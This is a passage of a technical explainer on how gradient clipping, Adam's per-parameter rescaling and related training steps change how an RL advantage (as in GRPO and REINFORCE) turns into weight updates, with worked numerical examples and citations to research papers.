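# How optimizer state, gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules separate an advantage from the weight change it causes

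## What an advantage is and how it becomes a change in the weights

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. One of the main current uses of reinforcement learning is the later training of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on problems whose answers a program can check.

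Training algorithms compute an advantage, which is roughly a measure of how well a behaviour scored. Gradient clipping, the Adam optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, weight decay and rounding all come between the advantage and the changed network, and each can alter the size of the change. Two attempts with the same advantage can therefore change the network by very different amounts. People often say that training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to how well it scored, but that description leaves out these operations.

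### From reward to advantage

The network acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An episode is one attempt at a task, with the actions taken and the reward received. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is the complete response. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per token.

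Training aims to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), where θ is the weights, τ is an episode, p(τ) is the probability of that episode under the policy and R(τ) is its reward. The obvious method is to compute the gradient of J, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise J fastest, and take a small step in that direction. But the sum runs over every possible episode, and there are too many to enumerate.

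The identity ∇p = p ∇log p avoids this problem. It turns the gradient of J, called the policy gradient, into Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ). This sum is an average over episodes that the policy generates, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a batch of them. Each sampled episode contributes its reward multiplied by the direction in weight space that makes its actions more likely.

The raw reward is a poor multiplier. If every response scores between 90 and 100, each sampled response gets a strong push toward higher probability, and the difference between good and bad responses shows only after a great many samples. So the algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. This reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient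 of that sum is zero, and so is the expected gradient of the log-probability. Multiplying that expected gradient by the baseline still gives zero.

The advantage is what remains after the subtraction. Shen and colleagues give the textbook definition, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the average future reward after taking action a in situation s, minus the average future reward from s when the policy selects the action. In practice, trainers have only estimates of it.

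The estimate most relevant to current language models comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Papers from 2026 such as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) still take it as their starting point. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

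A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

A positive advantage means the response scored above its group's mean. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the response, including tokens that did not affect the result.

Suppose eight responses each get a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero. The same reward of 1 can therefore give an advantage of 1, 2.65 or 0, depending on the other seven responses. Part of this variation comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which doubles the distance from the mean when half the answers are right and roughly triples it when one in eight is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this effect among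 the trade-offs of GRPO.

Including a response's own reward in the group mean is harmless, although it seems to violate the condition on baselines. For a group of eight, it only multiplies the difference between that reward and the mean of the *other* responses' rewards by 7/8. The standard deviation is a more serious departure from the derivation, because it also depends on the sampled responses and varies from prompt to prompt.

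### Williams's rule and the word "reinforcement"

The ancestor of these methods is a rule from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, every weight changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e.

Here α is the learning rate, r the reward and b the baseline. The last factor, e, is the weight's "characteristic eligibility", which is the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen output with respect to that weight. It measures how much a small change in the weight would have raised the chance of that output. The rule's name, REINFORCE, stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, now called the advantage. For episodes of several steps with one reward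 at the end, Williams sums the eligibilities over the steps and multiplies the sum by the same offset reward. GRPO does much the same with the tokens of a response.

Williams proved that the average weight change under this rule never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is exactly α times that gradient when all weights share one α. The proof requires that α depend only on the weights and on time. A learning-rate schedule meets this condition, but Adam divides each weight's change by a quantity that depends on the gradients just sampled, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network trained with Adam.

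Williams uses "reinforcement" for the incoming signal, the number r that the environment sends to the network. This was normal usage. Barto, writing in the mid-1990s, remarks that evaluative feedback is often called reinforcement feedback and "need not involve pleasure or pain", and *REINFORCE Algorithms*, a short restatement of the rule, still calls r "the current reinforcement". Many later writers instead use the word for the effect on the network, as in "training reinforces a behaviour" or "training reinforces whatever computation inside the network produced it". A sentence such as "this episode was strongly reinforced" can therefore mean any of three things.

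- Assigned credit: the episode received a large advantage.
- Weight change: the episode moved the weights a long way.
- Behaviour change: the probability of the episode's actions rose a lot.

Assigned credit is easy to find because the trainer computes it and can log it. Finding the weight change requires following the optimizer's arithmetic, and finding the behaviour change requires comparing the probabilities of the same actions before and after the update. The three often move together, but they can diverge, and sometimes an action's probability falls even though its advantage is positive.

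### From the advantage to a new policy

In a typical run the order of operations is as follows.

1. The trainer scores the episodes in a batch and computes an advantage for each.
2. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, gives the gradient of the log-probability of each episode's actions. Multiplied by the advantage, this is the episode's gradient contribution, and the contributions add up to the batch gradient.
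3. If the batch gradient is longer than a set threshold, global-norm clipping shrinks it to that length.
4. Adam replaces the gradient with a ratio of two running averages, which carry information from earlier batches.
5. The trainer multiplies the result by the learning rate, which follows a schedule, and weight decay pulls each weight slightly toward zero.
6. The computer stores the new weights in a number format of limited precision, and rounding can erase small changes.
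7. The new weights define a new policy, which generates the next episodes.

GRPO has another kind of clipping, inside step 2, that is easy to confuse with step 3. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. If the advantage is positive and this ratio is above an upper limit, or the advantage is negative and the ratio is below a lower limit, the advantage term for that token contributes no gradient. The ratio is 1 on the first update after the model writes new responses, so the limits can take effect only when the trainer reuses the batch for more updates. This clipping rule can be changed without changing how advantages are estimated. *OR Else* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the clipped objective.

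Without clipping, Adam, weight decay and rounding, and with a constant learning rate, what is left is plain gradient descent, or SGD. (Strictly it is ascent, because reward should go up; the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed.) Writing A_i for the advantage of episode i and g_i for the gradient of the log-probability of its actions, the whole update is

weight change = learning rate × (A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + …),

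apart from a constant for the batch size. This update has five convenient properties. It is proportional to the advantage: doubling A_i doubles what episode i adds. It is additive over episodes, so that each one's share is the same whatever else is in the batch, once the advantages are fixed. It is independent of history, because only the current weights and the current batch enter the formula. It is zero when every advantage is zero. And it scales every weight alike, in the sense that one learning rate converts gradient into movement everywhere. The weights still move by different amounts, since their gradients differ.

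If all training worked this way, an episode's weight change would equal the learning rate times the advantage times the gradient. But the remaining steps violate the five properties one by one.

| Step | Properties it breaks |
|---|---|
| Global-norm clipping, when the threshold is exceeded | Proportional; additive |
| Adam's division by the root of its average squared gradient | Proportional; additive; independent of history; same scale for every weight |
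| Adam's running average of gradients | Independent of history; zero at zero advantage |
| Learning-rate schedule | Independent of history, through the step count only |
| Weight decay | Zero at zero advantage |
| Rounding | Proportional; additive; same scale for every weight |

A batch whose advantages are all zero can still move the weights a little, even before the optimizer's effects are considered. GRPO's standard objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training, and that penalty has its own gradient. Runs without the penalty do not have this problem.

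### Equal advantages, unequal gradients

Equal advantages do not produce equal weight changes, even under plain gradient descent, because each advantage is multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability, which varies from action to action. This does not contradict any of the five properties.

The smallest example has two actions and two weights. Each weight is the score of one action, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each action's score by the sum of both exponentials. If the policy takes an action that had probability p, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own score and −(1 − p) with respect to the other score. The results below use an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

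| Probability before | Gradient for the action's own score | Change in that score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.902 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.117 |

Both actions receive the same credit, but the weight change is nine times larger for the unlikely action. Its probability also rises nearly ten times as much in percentage points, and in relative terms it rises by 17%, compared with 0.2% for the likely action. This difference has been implicit in the method since the beginning. Williams gives the eligibility of a simple on-off unit as (y − p) times the input, where y is the unit's output, and with y = 1 that produces the same 0.1 and 0.9.

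The policy takes the likely action nine times as often, which offsets the smaller push that action gets each time. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, the total push in favour of each action is the same over many episodes. If both actions always earned the same advantage, these pushes would cancel exactly, which is why subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. But the balance holds only on average. In a single episode, the unlikely action changes the network nine times as much as the likely one would for the same advantage.

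Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, show that the same thing happens in real language models. They prove that, for a single token, the size of the gradient at any layer's activations (the intermediate values inside the network) lies between two bounds, both proportional to 1 − p, assuming there is a limit to how much each layer can shrink or stretch signals. At the output scores, the two bounds are equal when there are only two possible tokens, and the gradient's size is exactly √2 × (1 − p), as in the example above. With a real vocabulary, the bounds differ. The proof does not cover the gradient over the weights, but they measured it while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO and found that it was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

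They next updated the model using only the tokens with probability below 0.25, and the resulting pattern of probability changes closely matched that of a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 moved more in this update, which excluded them, than in an update that used only them. All tokens share the same weights, so a large gradient from one token changes the probabilities of many others.

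As a result, a positive advantage does not ensure that a token's probability rises. Among tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after the update. Yang and colleagues measured this with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, averaging over ten batches, while their actual training runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Measuring with plain gradient descent isolates what happens before Adam has any influence, but the figure may not hold in ordinary training runs.

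The small gradients of likely tokens still matter. When Yang and colleagues removed high-probability tokens from training, performance dropped significantly. When they reduced the advantages of unlikely tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model performed 35.9% better on puzzles than with ordinary GRPO, but a larger model gained only about one point on mathematics benchmarks. The reduction was mild at the setting used for the puzzles, where a token with probability 0.1 kept 73% of its advantage and a token with probability 0.9 kept 97%. This would narrow the ninefold gap in the two-action example to just under sevenfold.

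Response length can also change how much each token counts in the update. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a token with the same advantage in a 100-token response. Some later versions, including the one in Yang and colleagues' experiments, average over all the tokens in the batch instead. Anyone comparing two episodes therefore needs to know which version the trainer used.

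Interest in these details comes partly from a dispute about what reward does to an AI system. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that a trained network need not have reward as its goal. On this view, the strength of reinforcement is how far the weights or the behaviour moved, which the advantage alone does not determine.

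## Gradient clipping: checking whether a batch was scaled down

Backpropagation leaves the trainer with one gradient for the whole batch, a list of numbers with one entry per weight. The length of this gradient, also called its norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Global-norm clipping compares the length with a threshold c and replaces the gradient g with

g × min(1, c / length of g).

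Gradient clipping leaves a gradient unchanged if its length is at most c. It scales down every entry of a longer gradient by the same factor, so that the new length is exactly c. This differs from the clipping of probability ratios in GRPO and its predecessor PPO.

The rule comes from *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), which dealt with networks that process a sequence by applying the same weights at every position. Gradients in these networks can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, and one step along such a gradient can move the weights far from where earlier training had left them. Tomas Mikolov had already limited each entry of the gradient separately, but that can change the gradient's direction. Scaling the whole gradient keeps its direction, so a small enough step still lowers the error on the current batch. In practice the two variants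 behaved similarly. The paper also describes clipping as a learning rate that adapts to the length of the current gradient. Under plain gradient descent, cutting a batch's gradient to a third of its length is exactly equivalent to training on that batch at a third of the learning rate.

### What one large episode does to the others

Clipping scales the whole batch's gradient by one factor, so an episode that contributed three times as much as another in the same batch still does afterwards. Each batch has its own factor, so clipping can change the ratio between episodes from different batches.

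Suppose fifteen episodes each contribute a gradient of length 0.2, after any division by the batch size, and these gradients are mutually perpendicular. Their combined length is √(15 × 0.2²) = 0.77, which is below a clipping threshold of 1, so clipping leaves them unchanged. If the batch also includes a sixteenth episode whose gradient is perpendicular to the others and has length 3, the combined length becomes √(0.6 + 9) = 3.10, and clipping scales every gradient to 0.32 of its size. The first fifteen shrink from 0.2 to 0.065, although their advantages stay the same because the sixteenth episode comes from another prompt.

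| Batch | Each small episode | Large episode | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen small episodes, threshold 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.77 |
| All sixteen, no clipping | 0.2 | 3 | 3.10 |
| All sixteen, threshold 1 | 0.065 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The same, with the large episode's advantage doubled | 0.033 | 0.99 | 1 |

With clipping, an episode's contribution to the gradient is not proportional to its advantage. In the last row, doubling the large episode's advantage raises its contribution by about 2% and halves the other episodes' contributions. Doubling all sixteen advantages would not change the clipped gradient.

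Real gradients are not perpendicular, so whether a batch exceeds the threshold depends on how closely its episodes' gradients align as well as on how large each one is. If the fifteen small contributions all pointed the same way, their total would have a norm of 3, and clipping would scale them down even without a sixteenth. If they pointed in opposing directions, they would partly cancel.

Some batches are very uneven. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 12-billion-parameter model as a customer-service agent. In a few conversations, every token after some point had a gradient about 1,000 times the median, and the limits on probability ratios did not catch this. The trainers dropped any sequence whose gradient was too long for its advantage, loss weight and number of tokens. Only 1.5% of sequences were dropped, but they would have supplied,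 on average, 37% of the summed squared gradient lengths in an update. If the gradients were perpendicular, removing that 37% would shorten the batch gradient by about a fifth. If the batch gradient were still long enough to be clipped, each remaining sequence would contribute about 26% more. The dropped sequences contributed nothing to the weight change, although they had advantages too.

The excess length can also come from one part of the network. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes a training run in which an AI agent adjusted the optimizer and traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes it logged to a single component. Under the global threshold, a spike there also shrank the updates to all the other components. The agent gave each block of weights its own threshold, based on that block's recent gradient lengths. This keeps a spike in one block from shrinking the updates to the others, but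 it changes the gradient's direction.

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, found a similar concentration in a network that was pre-trained on images and then trained to control simulated robots from recorded data. One normalisation layer dominated the gradient, whose size after clipping clustered around the threshold of 0.25. Takagi argues that clipping erased the differences in gradient size, and that this may partly explain why the network scored 2.6 on a task where a randomly initialised one scored 67.7. The training imitated recorded actions and used no advantages, but clipping would also erase differences in gradient size that came from advantages.

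### Clipping episodes one at a time

Per-episode clipping, usually called per-sample clipping, applies a threshold to each episode's contribution before the trainer sums them. Privacy researchers use it to limit how much any one person's data can affect a network. Unlike global clipping, it changes the ratios between contributions in a batch. In the example above, a per-episode threshold of 1 would cut the large contribution from 3 to 1 and leave the others at 0.2, so the large episode would count five times as much as a small one instead of fifteen.

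A per-episode threshold of 0.2 would make all sixteen contributions equal in size. The size of an advantage would then have no effect, because it only scales the episode's gradient and clipping undoes that scaling. The advantage's sign would still matter, because it determines whether the actions become more or less likely.

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, propose per-sample clipping as a defence against very noisy gradients. On an image-recognition task, it beat both unclipped training and global clipping, even counting the extra computing time. Their threshold rises with a sample's position in the batch, so two gradients of the same length can shrink by different amounts.

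They also tested a version that needs less computation. Trainers often process a large batch in several smaller pieces, add up the gradients, and usually clip only the total. Clipping each piece's gradient separately improved the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. With this version, an episode's contribution depends on which piece it is in. Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method would help there.

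### Thresholds of 1 and thresholds of 0.05

*Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) calls a threshold of 1 the common rule of thumb in large-scale training. By its rough figures, 80% of gradients are shorter than 1 and 98% are shorter than 2, so clipping scales down a minority of batches, most of them by less than half. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the same threshold for reinforcement learning with GRPO, using AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000001.

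Some runs use a much lower clipping threshold. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems, using volunteers' computers around the world. They traced early spikes in the gradient largely to GRPO's lack of an upper limit on the probability ratio when the advantage is negative. Adding a limit made training much more stable, but the gradient's length still crept upward as training went on, even without spikes. This growth was worse in larger models and often came before a collapse.

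Jaghouar and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1 delayed the growth and the collapse "without significantly impeding convergence", but did not remove the instability. Their two main runs used 0.1. Rewards on the training tasks rose during both, but benchmark scores changed little from those of the starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. For example, the score on one mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, while the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5.

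*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model to write fast code for graphics processors. After about 40 steps, the model's reasoning, which had always begun with "Okay,", started to open with variants such as "Okay Amigos". Repetitive nonsense followed at around step 63. A penalty for drifting from the original model slowed learning and did not help. A clipping threshold of 0.05, together with a change in how the loss accounts for response length, delayed the nonsense until step 100. *Kevin* introduced these two changes together, so the delay cannot be credited to clipping alone.

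A low threshold can erase differences in gradient length between batches, which matters for anyone measuring reinforcement. If nearly every batch gradient is longer than c, clipping gives nearly every batch a gradient of length c. For example, a threshold of 0.05 shrinks a gradient of length 0.2 to a quarter of its length and one of length 2 to a fortieth, so the tenfold difference between them disappears. Nobile and Grohs saw this on a small test problem with noisy gradients, most of them longer than the threshold of 1. Their results for clipping were indistinguishable from those for a method that always gives every gradient the same length.

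In that situation the combined gradient of a batch has a fixed length, c. If n episodes make equal and perpendicular contributions, each contribution is scaled to length c/√n, whatever the size of their common advantage. An episode's contribution would be twice as long in a batch where only four responses have non-zero advantages as in one where sixteen do. Whether this describes a particular run can't be determined from the number 0.05 alone, because it depends on the run's gradient lengths, which vary with the model and with how the trainer averages the loss.

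### Clipping followed by Adam

Under plain gradient descent, the weight change scales with the clipping factor. Adam instead divides a running average of recent gradients, the first moment, by the square root of a running average of their squares, the second moment. If every gradient in a run shrinks to a tenth, the numerator and the denominator both shrink to a tenth and the update stays the same. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this for a constant factor applied from the first step of the run, provided that epsilon, the small constant in Adam's denominator, is negligible. The result does not cover ordinary clipping, whose factor changes from batch to batch.

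When the threshold c binds at every step, every clipped gradient has length c, so lowering c from 0.1 to 0.05 halves them all. Adam cancels the halving, so the two thresholds produce the same updates, apart from the effect of epsilon. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) notes that with per-episode clipping, once the threshold is below the shortest gradient in the data, lowering it further changes nothing under Adam.

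Such a run still differs from one without clipping, because a batch with a gradient ten times longer than usual has no more weight in the running averages than any other batch. If INTELLECT-2 used Adam or a close relative, as such runs usually do, its low threshold more likely helped by evening out the batches' influence and keeping extreme gradients out of the averages than by making all updates smaller.

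Clipping can keep one unusually large gradient from distorting the optimizer's running averages. Suppose the gradient for one weight has long been steady, and then one batch brings a gradient ten times as large. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first moment rises to 1.9 times its normal value and the root of the second moment to 1.05 times, so the update is 1.8 times its normal size. The excess in the first moment fades within a few dozen steps, but the root of the second moment stays slightly too large for a thousand steps or more, which makes later updates slightly too small. If clipping first scales the batch's gradient to a tenth, the averages do not change, but the ordinary episodes in that batch also enter them at a tenth of their size.

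In the simulation in *SPAM* (2025), likewise, the first moment took about 50 steps to recover from a spike, and the second moment had not recovered after 200. With other decay rates, the second moment can recover first. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that what remains of the spike in the first moment can then make later updates too large. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (2024) gives a theoretical worst case in which noise in the first gradient alone can slow Adam down for the rest of the run. Some newer methods therefore detect spikes separately for each weight. The method in *Training nGPT* (2026) limits each entry of the gradient based on that entry's history before the gradient reaches either moment, so a spike in one weight's gradient does not shrink the gradient for the others.

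Clipping matters more in some settings than in others. In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the language model GPT-2 using Adam with and without clipping, and found that clipping had no effect on training or test performance. They point out that Adam's division already acts as a kind of clipping. Batches of ordinary text may also vary less than batches of episodes, which would have left little for clipping to even out.

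### What to log

The basic record is the gradient's length before clipping at every optimizer step. The standard clipping function in PyTorch, the software library used for much of this work, returns this length. Lengths logged after clipping are much less useful, because every clipped step has the same value. The trainer may take several optimizer steps on one set of episodes (eight in the INTELLECT-2 runs), each with its own scaling factor.

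The scaling factor is min(1, c / length), where c is the clipping threshold and length is the gradient's length before clipping. Two episodes in the same optimizer step share this factor, so it cancels out when they are compared. Comparing episodes from different steps requires multiplying each gradient contribution by its step's factor. Identifying which episode caused the clipping takes more work because it requires the length of each episode's gradient separately.

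The share of steps with a factor below 1 shows how closely to check clipping, and the threshold is a poor guide to that share. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a language model's initial training on text, reports that with a threshold of 1, clipping was active on 0.16% of steps once training had settled. The rough figures in *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* imply about 20% for the same threshold. A threshold that is too high never takes effect. *AutoClip* (2020) describes a common way to choose one, which is to start training and watch the gradient lengths first.

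If the share of clipped batches is near zero, clipping can be ignored for most episodes. If it is near 100%, clipping gives nearly every batch's gradient the same length, so the size of an advantage matters only relative to the rest of its batch. In between, judging an advantage's effect requires the scaling factor for that particular step.

The log should also record steps and episodes that the trainer threw away, because the clipping factor does not show them. The *OPEN-1B* run skipped five optimizer steps each time the gradient's length exceeded 5, which happened twice. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the gradient lengths in their own logs, taken before clipping, do not measure the size of AdamW's updates.

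## Adam's per-parameter rescaling: working out what is left of an advantage's size

After clipping, the batch gradient goes to the optimizer, which in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is commonly Adam or its variant AdamW, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes. Because Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of that parameter's gradient size, multiplying every advantage in a run by the same number has almost no effect on the weight changes. An advantage's size still matters relative to the others in the run, but the same gradient can move one weight a thousand times as far as another.

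### Adam's equations

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, apply the same rule to each weight separately. Let g_t be the weight's entry in the batch gradient at step t. Adam keeps two running averages, which both start at zero:

m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

With the default decay rates, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first moment, m, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the second moment, v.

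Because both averages start at zero, they are too small at first. After t steps, v is a sum of all the squared gradients so far, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1 − β₂^t. That total is 0.001 after one step and still only 0.26 after 300. Bias correction divides each average by its total:

m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t)

v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

The correction to m becomes negligible within a few dozen steps. The correction to v lasts much longer and is still large at the end of a reinforcement learning run of a few hundred steps. In such a run, v̂ is close to a plain average of all the squared gradients since the start.

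The update is

weight change = α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

Here α is the learning rate, and ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba minimise an error, so they subtract this quantity. AdamW's weight decay is a separate term outside the fraction.

Kingma and Ba call m̂/√v̂ the signal-to-noise ratio. If a weight's gradient is the same at every step, the ratio is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate, whether the gradient is large or tiny. If the gradient keeps its size but changes sign at random, its values partly cancel in m but not in v, and the ratio typically has a magnitude of about 0.23. A small gradient that stays the same across batches can therefore move a weight further than a large one whose sign keeps changing.

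### Doubling every reward in a run

Adam cancels a constant factor in the rewards just as it cancels a constant clipping factor. Suppose a trainer repeats a run with the same starting weights and the same random numbers, but multiplies every gradient by a positive constant c. Each m̂ becomes c times as large and each v̂ becomes c² times as large, so if epsilon is negligible, the constant cancels:

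c m̂ / √(c² v̂) = m̂ / √v̂.

The first update is therefore the same in both runs. The same weights then generate the same episodes, so the second gradient is again c times the original. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the two runs produce identical networks.

Including epsilon gives an exact version of this result:

c m̂ / (c √v̂ + ε) = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/c).

Multiplying all the gradients by c has the same effect as dividing epsilon by c. Doubling them is equivalent to lowering epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which hardly matters for a weight whose √v̂ is far above 10⁻⁸.

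If the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, doubling every reward doubles every advantage, and Adam then cancels the factor of two. In GRPO the factor cancels earlier, because the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation.

The cancellation requires every gradient in the run to change by the same factor. A penalty for drifting from a reference model breaks this condition because its gradient does not grow with the rewards. Doubling the advantages would then give them more weight relative to the penalty. A fixed clipping threshold can also break the condition, since larger gradients exceed it more often. Changing the reward scale partway through a run breaks it too, because the running averages then mix gradients from the old scale with gradients from the new one.

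On the first step, bias correction makes m̂ equal to g and √v̂ equal to |g|, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly the learning rate α, again ignoring epsilon, whatever the advantages were.

Advantages can still determine the direction of that movement. Suppose one episode pushes a weight by +3 units and another by −1. The sum is +2, so the weight moves up by α. Doubling the second episode's advantage changes the sum to +1, and the weight still moves up by α. Quadrupling it instead changes the sum to −1, and the weight moves down by α. Many runs start with a learning rate near zero and raise it gradually, so this first movement is usually small.

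### Relative sizes within a batch

Later in a run, an advantage's size affects how far the weights move as well as the direction. By then √v̂ depends mostly on earlier batches. The current batch supplies about 1% of v̂ at step 100 and 0.1% in a long run, so unless its gradient is unusually large, the denominator is nearly fixed before the batch arrives. Once the correction to m has faded, episode i's immediate effect on a weight is approximately

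α (1 − β₁) × A_i g_i / (√v̂ + ε),

where A_i g_i is the episode's contribution to that weight's gradient, after clipping and any division by the batch size. Doubling one episode's advantage nearly doubles its effect, provided that the change does not alter the clipping factor. If two episodes push on the same weight, Adam preserves the ratio between their pushes.

An experiment from October 2026 shows the difference between overall scale and relative size, although it did not involve reinforcement learning. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues trained a small network to forecast three sine waves with scales in the ratio 1 : 3.2 : 10. They measured squared error in the original units, which multiplied the three waves' gradients by factors in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100. Advantages in that ratio would multiply episodes' gradients in the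 same way.

With plain gradient descent, the network learned the largest wave about 50 times faster than the smallest. Adam reduced this gap to about tenfold but kept the order, with the error falling below a set threshold after about 10 steps for the largest wave, 20 for the middle one and 105 for the smallest. When Stepka and colleagues removed the unequal factors by measuring the error on rescaled waves, the network learned all three in about 10 steps. Adam had cancelled the gradient's overall size but had not changed which wave dominated it.

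Scaling the whole batch gradient to length 1 did not remove the gap either. The training used fixed targets and no rewards, so the tenfold figure does not measure how large the gap would be between episodes with different advantages.

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence from reinforcement learning that some tasks dominate a batch. The study used GRPO to train models on several tasks at once, drawing from each task with equal probability. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient length was up to 15 times as large for programming problems as for mathematics problems. In a separate mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics problems, so the gradient was up to 5.7 times as long.

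Advantages did not explain these differences in gradient size between tasks. Gradient size was roughly proportional to absolute advantage within a task, but the same absolute advantage could come with very different gradients in different tasks. Financial questions, for example, produced much larger gradients than mathematics problems. Absolute advantage is therefore a poor guide to how gradient sizes compare between an arithmetic episode and a programming episode, though it is a reasonable one among episodes of the same task.

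Learning was not faster on the tasks with larger gradients either. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture and one of the smallest increases in reward. When Wu and colleagues drew more problems from the tasks with larger gradients, the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores fell in both mixtures.

Wu and colleagues compare the imbalance to training arithmetic at 5.7 times the learning rate of the other tasks. That comparison is exact for plain gradient descent. Under Adam, it would apply to weights that receive gradients from several tasks, because those tasks share a denominator. If only one task contributes gradients to a weight, that task alone sets the denominator, and dividing by it removes the difference in scale.

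Changing the relative sizes of advantages need not change the final performance much. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares versions of a training recipe, each given 16,000 GPU-hours. One version replaced the recipe's usual scaling of advantages with scaling within each prompt's group, as in GRPO. Training levelled off at the same performance, within the 0.02 margin of error. This result concerns overall score, and two runs can reach the same score while weighting a particular episode differently.

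### The same push on two weights

Adam uses a separate denominator for each weight, so equal gradient contributions can move two weights by very different amounts. Suppose an episode contributes 10⁻⁶ to the gradient of each of two weights, whose typical gradients are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. With β₁ at 0.9, a tenth of that contribution enters each weight's first moment immediately.

| | First weight | Second weight |
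|---|---|---|
| Typical gradient (√v̂) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Push from the episode | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Movement under plain gradient descent | 0.000001 of the learning rate | 0.000001 of the learning rate |
| Immediate movement under Adam | 0.0001 of the learning rate | 0.1 of the learning rate |

The second weight moves a thousand times as far as the first, though the default epsilon would reduce the second weight's movement by about 1%. The first moment applies the rest of each push over later steps.

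The length of an episode's gradient is therefore not enough to work out how far Adam moved the network. Of two episodes with equal advantages and equally long gradients, one could cause far more movement because its gradient is concentrated on weights whose gradients are usually small. Adam also changes the direction of the update, since it scales the gradient's entries by different amounts. Working out an episode's effect requires dividing each entry of its gradient using the second moments from that step.

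A weight that has had no gradient until now is an extreme case. Its first non-zero gradient g gives m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², so the gradient's size cancels when Adam divides m by √v, even though the run is already under way. If epsilon is negligible, the weight moves by about 1.6 times the learning rate at step 300, and by about 3.2 times after several thousand steps, which is the largest step Kingma and Ba describe. An advantage of 0.1 and one of 2.65 would move it equally far. In a language model, this can happen to a rare token's input embedding when an episode contains that token for the first time in the run.

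### Epsilon and the MiniMax-M1 settings

These calculations mostly assume that epsilon is much smaller than √v̂. For a steady gradient of size g, the movement per step is

α × g / (g + ε).

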